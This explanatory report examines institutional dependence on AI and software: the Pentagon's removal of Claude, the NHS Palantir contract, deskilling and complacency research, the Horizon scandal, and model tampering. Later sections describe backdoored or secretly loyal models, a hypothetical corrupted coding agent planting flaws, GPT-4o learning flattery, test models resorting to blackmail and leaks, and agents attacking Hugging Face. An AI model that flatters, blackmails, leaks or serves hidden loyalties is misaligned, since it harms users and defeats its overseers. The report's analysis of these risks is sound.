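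Managers can apply similar pressure inside an organization. One US official said that staff are not allowed to bring in work until they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force them to learn to use AI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Some organizations refuse such systems. Greater Manchester declined to join the National Health Service (NHS) data platform run by the US company Palantir, and Switzerland's army evaluated Palantir five times and rejected it each time, according to Tech Trenches. Neither has to match a competitor's prices, but an army might feel a similar pressure if it believed its likely enemies were gaining from such systems.

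### The Pentagon removes Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a large customer giving up a frontier model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Staff used Claude to search large datasets, summarize intelligence reports and write software. Palantir had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting.

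Anthropic refused to lift its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons and existing law was unprepared for AI surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes, arguing that a supplier should have no veto over military operations and that it could not trust Anthropic to keep the software working during them.

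On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave six months to those, like the Pentagon, that had built them into their work. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company. Two or three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Claude within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and would consider them only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", so a commander seeking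 one more or less had to show that the activity depended on Claude.

Other customers left much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Ten defence start-ups with one investor in common were replacing it within about a week (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). By contrast, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). They were all giving up the same company's products, so the difference probably came mostly from how far each had built its work around them. Leaving quickly doesn't prove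 that leaving was easy, since the civilian agencies had an order from the president and may have put up with worse results.

A Reuters report in Military Times describes how the change affected the Pentagon's staff. Some went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers were losing the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) they had built to sift large amounts of data. Some people deliberately delayed because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

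The move to other models went faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told Vincent and other reporters that Maven had moved "months ago". So the Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline by at least a week, unless exemptions covered the remaining 10%. A spokesperson later said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

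The removal may be less complete than that sounds. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, but he did not rule out other uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in about April, after the order to remove the company's products.

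Even so, most of the work moved in about six months, half the lower end of Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon may have shortened its approvals or relied on exemptions, or the estimate may have been too high. The people best placed to estimate how hard it would be to leave a system are often the ones who would have to do the work, and many of those who spoke to Reuters preferred Claude.

The Pentagon also had advantages that most customers lack. It could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements, which kept T small for much of its work. Anthropic could not change or shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, whereas the operator of an ordinary hosted chatbot can withdraw it overnight. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and OpenAI and xAI had capable models to sell. Claude had arrived only two years earlier, so the staff who returned to Excel had presumably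 used it before then.

The financial cost and the loss of performance are much less clear. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and had a strong motive to say so. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home produced as much as four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so this isn't a comparison of Claude with the models that replaced it.

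The Pentagon also does not seem to have known at first where it was using Claude, since it had to order its contractors to find out and report how far they relied on it. When a federal appeals court upheld one of two designations of Anthropic on 25 September, the majority wrote that Hegseth had preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every possible use by every main contractor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court had struck down the other designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael himself said that relying on a single model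 had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

### The NHS and Palantir

The British government's contract allowed it to leave Palantir's NHS platform in early 2027, but it decided to stay. The platform links hospital records and helps staff schedule operations and reduce waiting lists, so the case mostly concerns ordinary data software rather than AI.

It was easy for the NHS to start using Palantir's software. During the Covid pandemic, it got the software for £1 under emergency rules, according to Tech Trenches. In 2023 NHS England gave a group led by Palantir a seven-year contract worth £330 million, with a break clause that let the government leave after the first term.

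In June 2026 the Commons science committee called Palantir's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness" and recommended using the break clause in its NHS contract. The health committee also opposed an extension that month, and the government was conducting a full review, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). In September the health minister warned the health committee that a replacement was unlikely by March 2027 under normal procurement. Ministers came to think that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", a phrase The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* quotes from the Financial Times.

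On 16 November James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told Parliament that Palantir's NHS contract would run until March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination", according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take about 18 months. Frith said he wanted "less dependence on any single supplier", but did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

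If choosing a supplier takes 18 months, the government would have had to start by about September 2025 to have a replacement in March 2027. The science committee made its recommendation nine months after that. By then, the government still had formal control through the break clause, but it was too late to choose a replacement by March 2027 under normal rules.

The government may have had an alternative to extending Palantir's contract. According to *One end date is not an exit*, a critical commentary by europeanpowell, the campaign group Foxglove says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If Foxglove is right, the government could have ended the contract in March 2027 and still had Palantir's help until March 2029, when the extended contract ends.

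It is also hard to tell how much the NHS depends on the platform. NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as live on it in June, but 52 of them did not use any of its applications, according to a health department official cited second-hand by The Week. Those 52 would presumably lose very little if the platform were removed. NHS England credits the platform's discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement compared with hospitals that didn't use it. Even if the Health Foundation is right and the tool did little for patients, removing it could be disruptive because staff have arranged their work around it.

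Changing supplier may also solve less than critics hope. TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*, an opinion piece by a software company executive, argues that a British replacement for Palantir would inherit the NHS's old computer systems and its confusion over who is responsible for what.

The housing ministry managed to replace its Palantir system. In March 2022 Palantir offered to run the system for Homes for Ukraine, a refugee housing scheme, for free, and had it working in nine days. Six months later the ministry was paying £4.5 million under a contract it had awarded without a tender. It then renewed for £5.5 million because leaving looked riskier than staying, Tech Trenches reports. By September 2025 the ministry had its own replacement, which saves it millions of pounds a year. Palantir says this proves that the ministry was never locked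 in. The ministry was able to leave, but it first paid for two contracts that it might not have chosen if leaving had been as easy as joining.

### Skills that fade and skills never learned

Pentagon staff could go back to Excel because they still knew how to use it. After ten or twenty years with a system, some people will have forgotten how to work without it, and others will never have learned. Those who forgot may recover the skill with practice, but those who never learned need a course and a teacher who still knows the work.

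*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of fading skill in users of AI. The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only the examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

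A drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with the tool on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. The doctors may just have been looking less carefully, which could be quicker to reverse.

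Evidence from older automation is somewhat reassuring. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. If other work is similar, people may keep the routine skills of a job but lose some of the judgement they would need when the automation fails. However, the study was small, and all the pilots had learned to fly by hand first.

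In a randomized trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most when checking an AI's work. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

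Because Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, their study is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But it covered one short session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or whether those who used AI would catch up on the job. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write all the code tended to do badly. They chose how to use it, though, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

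In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned different kinds of assistant to nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in mathematics lessons. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students who had only their books and notes. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, the same students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Other students used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice gave students no measurable advantage once they had to work alone.

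An employer may not notice this kind of loss for years. A hospital has a fallback as long as its older doctors can still write discharge letters, even if none of the younger ones can. As the older doctors retire, the fallback shrinks without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital also loses the people who could have taught the others, so T grows even if the software and the contract stay the same.

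## Why people stop checking systems that usually work

The hospital's older doctors may stop reading its discharge letters properly long before they retire. A doctor should compare each of the chatbot's drafts with the patient's notes before signing it. Suppose a doctor signs twelve letters a day and one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that matters, such as a wrong dose. A careful doctor will find a mistake about once every eight working days. If the supplier improves the chatbot until only three drafts in a thousand are wrong, the doctor will find one about once every 28 working days. The doctor spends two minutes on each letter in between and finds nothing. Doctors with a full waiting room soon find that they can skim without anything bad seeming to happen.

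Complacency means checking a system less than its real risk of error warrants, because it has usually been right. Checking less isn't always complacent. Suppose a system drafts a hospital's letters, and a careful reading costs £1 of a doctor's time and catches nine mistakes in ten. Each mistake that slips through costs £200 on average. If 1% of letters are wrong, each reading saves an average of £1.80 (0.01 × 0.9 × £200), so it is worth doing. If 0.3% are wrong, it saves 54p, and the hospital would do better to spend the time on patients. But if a mistake costs £2,000, a reading saves £5.40 even at the lower error rate, and doctors who stop checking are being complacent.

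Doctors can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, because they notice the two minutes every time but may never hear what happened to a patient who went home with the wrong dose.

### How a better system can let more errors through

At 120 letters a day, the hospital sends 10,000 in about twelve weeks. With the original chatbot, 100 of them are wrong. The doctors catch 90% of those, so 10 wrong letters go out. With the improved chatbot only 30 are wrong, but suppose the doctors now skim and catch just 60% of them. Then 12 wrong letters reach patients, two more than before.

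The number of errors that get through is

N × e × m

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong and m is the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. A more reliable system therefore lets more errors through if m rises by a larger factor than e falls. In the example, e falls by a factor of 3.3 (from 1% to 0.3%) while m rises by a factor of 4 (from 10% to 40%). If the doctors had still caught two thirds of the mistakes, the two effects would have cancelled out.

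The trap exists only while a system is good enough for people to relax but not yet good enough to do without them. Once fewer than 0.1% of letters are wrong, fewer than 10 wrong ones go out even if nobody reads any of them. The rise from 10 to 12 wrong letters is also small compared with the loss from relaxing, since doctors who had stayed careful would have let only 3 through.

A manager who counts the mistakes that doctors report would see the number fall from 90 to 18, which makes the chatbot look five times as good as before. It is only about three times as good, and more patients are getting wrong letters. When doctors skim, they report fewer mistakes, and the lower count then seems to justify more skimming.

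The catch rates here are made up. A real catch rate could fall even if readers stayed just as attentive, because a supplier will probably fix the obvious mistakes first, and the ones that remain may be hard to spot.

### Bainbridge on the work left to people

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where a computer runs the process and a worker watches it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers think people are unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The worker is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the rare emergencies.

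A worker who monitors an automated plant has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but skills fade without practice. An experienced worker can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. It then becomes hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the worker's attempt to fix it. The worker also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but a worker responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

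Watching a computer is harder than it might seem. Studies going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made workers write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

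Her most serious objection is that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, even a worker who never gets bored has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. The computer also works too fast for anyone to follow its reasoning as it goes. The worker can only judge whether the results look roughly acceptable.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Chatbots do badly by this standard, because a letter that gives the wrong dose is usually as well written as a correct one.

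Bainbridge's article is mostly argument, with few measurements of her own, and part of it applies only where things happen fast. A doctor who suspects a letter is wrong can put it aside and check the patient's notes, but the crew of a failing aircraft has no time to do this. Bainbridge herself said that a process can stop automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. For slower work such as letters, her points about monitoring matter more than those about emergencies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. Companies that automated to save on staff are unlikely to want to spend money on this.

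### Experiments on complacency

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people watch a steady system less well. Forty people used a flight simulation on an ordinary PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice these themselves.

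The researchers varied how many malfunctions the routine caught. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

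Both results suggest that whether people keep checking a system depends on more than how good it is. Some of the people with constant reliability had a routine that was always poor, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as quality. And people who had nothing else to do kept checking. The doctor with a full waiting room is much like the participants who were also tracking and managing fuel, and might read letters well if that were the whole job. The last result doesn't refute Bainbridge's point about boredom, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures had to be fairly frequent for the researchers to count them, whereas a worker in a real plant may wait months for one.

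Raja Parasuraman, who led the experiment, reviewed the research with the psychologist Dietrich Manzey in 2010. They found complacency among both experts and novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice didn't fix it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. So a memo telling doctors to read more carefully will probably achieve little. Expertise helps doctors recognize a wrong dose only if they look at it.

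### Checking what a language model writes

Unlike a simulated gauge's reading, a chatbot's answer can be partly right and partly wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of research, describes several reasons why people easily accept such mistakes. Language models state made-up claims in the same confident tone as facts and add the citations and structure that readers associate with experts. They also tend to agree with the user, and people seldom check an answer that matches what they already believed. Since one chatbot can do many things well, users may assume that it does everything well. In one case the review mentions, lawyers filed a court brief citing six precedents that a chatbot had invented.

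People who are short of time are especially likely to accept an answer without checking it. According to the review, people usually rely too much on a system because checking would take more effort than they can spare, not because they decide to hand over responsibility.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 incidents in a public database of AI failures from 2015 to 2025 for cases in which people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of cases rose as AI use spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. But the database contains only reported failures, so it can't show how often people check well or how often their failure to check goes unnoticed. The researchers had three language models label the incidents and counted a case only if all three agreed. Two of the models came from OpenAI, and models from the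 same company tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although one of the researchers validated the labels.

Warnings and explanations can help. According to the review, experiments have shown that overreliance changes when a system indicates how likely its answer is to be correct. Some researchers have also tried systems that adapt their explanations, for instance by presenting the alternatives when confidence is low and supporting only the top answer when it is high. Extra steps that slow the user down also affect reliance. All the methods based on confidence are limited because language models still estimate their own uncertainty poorly, and users get no warning when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

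Even a fairly good warning system can shift the problem to the cases it doesn't mark. Suppose the original chatbot, with 100 wrong letters in 10,000, marks 500 letters as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones. Doctors who read only the marked letters and catch 95% of the mistakes in them will miss 4, plus all 20 in the letters they didn't read, so 24 wrong letters go out instead of 10. They do only a twentieth of the reading, though, which may be a good trade-off if the hospital knows it is making it, but a hospital that believes the warnings catch everything has the same problem as Bainbridge's plant with a broken alarm.

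### Horizon, the computer that courts believed

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when an institution assumes that a computer is right. The Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software with no AI in it, in 1999 for its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Faults in the software made branches seem to hold less money than they should, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting based on these figures.

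A change in the law had just made this easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer's records as evidence in a criminal court in England and Wales first had to show that the computer had been working properly. The section's repeal took effect in 2000, and since then courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

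The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, had advised the repeal. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports the lawyer Paul Marshall's criticism that this advice wrongly assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that most come from what the user typed. Horizon had bugs that subpostmasters could not see. The Post Office had argued for the repeal when the Law Commission asked for views.

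In theory, a subpostmaster could overcome the presumption with evidence that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office had that evidence and didn't disclose it. It prosecuted subpostmasters even though it knew Horizon had bugs they would not notice. According to Solicitors Journal, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many of those convicted went to prison, and many lost everything they had.

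The presumption also invites a mistake about probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accounting system covers 10,000 branches and produces a false shortfall in one monthly account in a thousand. That is 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 80 shortfalls, 60% of all shortfalls are false, even though 99.9% of accounts contain no false shortfall. The system is right about nearly all accounts, but that can mislead a court, because the defendant was picked out for having a shortfall and most shortfalls are false.

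Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts early warnings about Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. The magazine told the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and an action group formed that September. In 2015 the Post Office sacked Second Sight, the independent forensic firm investigating, and ended its mediation scheme. Around the same time, the Post Office's head of legal affairs sent the magazine a threatening letter. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was at fault, and lost in 2019. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the subpostmasters' convictions that still stood.

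More than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Many times more people received compensation than were prosecuted.

Complacency explains only part of the Horizon case. People in the 1993 experiment failed to notice a machine's errors, but the subpostmasters noticed Horizon's because they had to explain the missing money. Nobody with power over them would listen. The Post Office knew about the bugs, so its silence wasn't complacency either. The courts came closest to complacency, because they had a rule against asking whether the computer was wrong.

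The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributed the wrongful convictions more to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence than to the presumption, and noted that no change to the presumption would stop someone from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made concealment much easier. Under the old rule, the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon worked, and so either investigate the system's faults or lie about them, whereas the presumption let it say nothing.

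### Reform of the presumption

In January 2025 the government opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change the rule. Its main worry is how much work the prosecution would face if it had to prove that every phone and computer behind its evidence worked correctly. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, so cases could take much longer. The government also asked whether the law should treat an ordinary text message differently from a figure that software has calculated.

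Nothing had changed a year later, in February 2026, when the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would require reliability tests before courts admit computer evidence. Its briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), argues that AI and deepfakes make such tests more urgent.

On 10 March, the House of Lords debated Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Courts would have had to satisfy themselves that such evidence was reliable unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. That exception would answer most of the government's worry about delay, because few people dispute the contents of a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts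 work, instead of through the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that he also cited a letter from her about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and the courts in both countries continue to function.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place. New rules might help, but they would need to address Baroness Kidron's question in the debate about how an accused person can challenge a system without proper access to it. A right to dispute Horizon's figures would have done little for defendants if the Post Office had not disclosed its list of bugs.

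Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who first exposed the Capture cases, said the Post Office had told him it had no information about the program. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

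### When trust is justified

Too much checking also does harm. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore good advice from a machine, for example after seeing it make a mistake.

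People often act rationally when they rely on a system that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. The doctor is right 95% of the time, the program is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 590 questions, and the program will be right on about 495 of those. A doctor who always overrules the program will be wrong about 500 times instead of 100. Unless the doctor has information about the patient that the program lacks, it is sensible to defer to the program.

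But the doctor's opinion is still useful, because 95 of the program's 100 mistakes are among those 590 disagreements. If the hospital orders a better test for just those cases, which are 6% of the total, it can find nearly all of the program's mistakes. This works only if doctors form their own view before they see the program's answer. If they simply accept the answer, they will never disagree with it, and the 95 mistakes will be missed.

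Trust in a system is complacent unless good evidence supports it. A doctor who has signed 300 of a chatbot's letters without finding a mistake may feel sure of the chatbot, but if the doctor only skimmed them, that record is very weak evidence that the letters were correct. Even if someone checked all 300 thoroughly and found them correct, the hospital could be only about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters are wrong, since a system with a 1% error rate would produce 300 good letters in a row about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, someone would have to check about 3,000 without finding an error. The checked letters also have to resemble the ones the hospital will send next, because a good record on routine knee operations shows little about how the chatbot will handle a patient who takes eleven medicines.

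The evidence can also go out of date. Once the operator replaces the model, the 3,000 letters are evidence about a model the hospital no longer uses.

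## How a trusted system can be corrupted

A hospital that has checked 3,000 of its chatbot's letters has good evidence about the model as the supplier built it. If somebody later secretly altered the model to favour one company's drugs, most letters would still look fine, because whoever altered it would want to avoid detection.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI models from tampering, distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, which routine performance tests will probably reveal. A subverted model still does its job well but also advances the attacker's interests, so good test results don't rule subversion out. The model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A more ambitious attacker would want a secret loyalty, which makes a model work for somebody's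 benefit in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that backdoors are already feasible but that current models lack the abilities needed for the most sophisticated loyalties.

### Who could make the change

An outside attacker has to break into the operator's computers or tamper with something the operator takes from elsewhere, such as a supplier's software or text from the web. The operator's security staff have the best chance of noticing. If they miss the attack, a customer who watches its own network closely may still notice its effects.

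An employee may already have permission to edit the system. Colleagues who review changes should notice a bad one, provided nobody can bypass the review.

The operator's leaders can corrupt the system without bypassing any controls, because they decide who reviews what. They can order a change and describe it as a product decision. The staff who carry it out will know what they changed but may not know why, and to customers it will look like any other update. Tighter security does little to prevent this, since the leaders control the security too.

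A government could plant an agent among the staff. Where the law allows, it could also order the operator to change the system and keep the change secret. The few engineers and lawyers who knew would risk prosecution if they spoke. Foreign customers might have the most reason to worry, but they would have difficulty finding out.

A fault in training can corrupt a system even if no attacker has access to it. Developers may reward a model for one thing and find that it learns another. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and the model learned to flatter users. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes tests in which Anthropic gave 16 frontier models from various developers a goal and access to sensitive information, and put them under pressure. Most showed some tendency to blackmail people in the simulation, and some leaked confidential information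 in other set-ups. These situations were artificial, but OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. An unintended fault has no culprit and leaves no suspicious entry in the record of changes, so finding it depends mostly on the developer's tests and users' complaints.

Central management magnifies the effect in every case, because a single break-in, edit, order or training fault reaches all the customers. It also leaves fewer chances to catch a culprit. Suppose somebody wants to alter the dosing advice in a thousand hospitals. If each hospital runs its own system and has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that all thousand miss the tampering is about one in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If they all use one operator that is fifty times as likely to notice, the attacker still has a 50% chance of reaching every hospital.

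An attacker who doesn't care which hospital he breaches has an easier time when each hospital runs its own system, because he can look for the most careless one. A central operator probably protects better against a petty criminal and worse against someone who wants to affect a whole country.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the national case with an invented story set in 2028, when a few AI coding agents write nearly all new software at top American technology companies. Chinese spies, who used to attack programs one at a time, corrupt one of these agents, and it plants subtle flaws in the software of banks, arms companies and government agencies. The AI company discovers this nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe, so the victims have to rewrite years of work. The story depends on the flaws looking like ordinary bugs and on nobody investigating the extra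 bugs for nine months, which may make the attack seem easier to hide than it would be.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program may not be enough to tell whether it can be trusted. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and another program called a compiler turns it into instructions that a machine can run. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, pointed out in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that someone who reads the source code learns nothing about what the compiler added.

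Ken Thompson altered a C compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password of his choosing. He could then log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change, so he needed a second one. The compiler was itself written in C, and programmers made each new version by running its source code through the old version. Thompson made the compiler recognize its own source code and add both changes to the new version. After that, he could delete them from the source code. The source code of both programs would look clean to any reader, but every copy of the login program made with that compiler would let him in.

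A program can pass on something its source code doesn't contain. Thompson gave a harmless example in which programmers want the compiler to recognize a short code for a special character, the vertical tab. The first time, they have to write in the compiler's source code that this is character number 11. Once they have built that compiler and use it to compile later versions, they can replace the number in the source code with the short code, and each later version will still supply the 11.

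Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He thought the same trick would work in other tools, and would be harder to detect in the instructions built into the hardware. Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out trusting any computer, since nobody makes their own chips.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, written after Thompson's lecture, describes a way to check for this trick. An investigator translates the suspect compiler's clean source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, the final result should match it exactly, so any mismatch needs to be explained. Like a spare system that shares the original's flaw, the unrelated compiler gives no protection if it contains the same trick, but corrupting two unrelated compilers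 in the same way is much harder than corrupting one.

AI models are harder to check than Thompson's login program because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no source code shows what those numbers will do. Wheeler's comparison is also hard to apply to them, because two honest attempts to train a large model will usually produce different numbers. Models now help to write software too. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. A corrupted model could in principle write tools that corrupt its successor, as Thompson's compiler did, but that would be far more complicated than recognizing one login program.

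### SolarWinds and the trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Orion is not an AI system, and customers ran it on their own machines. But they all relied on SolarWinds for updates, and malicious code reached them through those updates.

Intruders were inside SolarWinds' networks as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The US government later identified them as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. They hid code in SolarWinds' Orion software while the company was building it, and the company then signed and distributed it as a normal update. A customer who checked the digital signature would have correctly confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds. Customers who installed it promptly, as security experts usually advise, let the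 intruders in, while some who had neglected their updates were safe.

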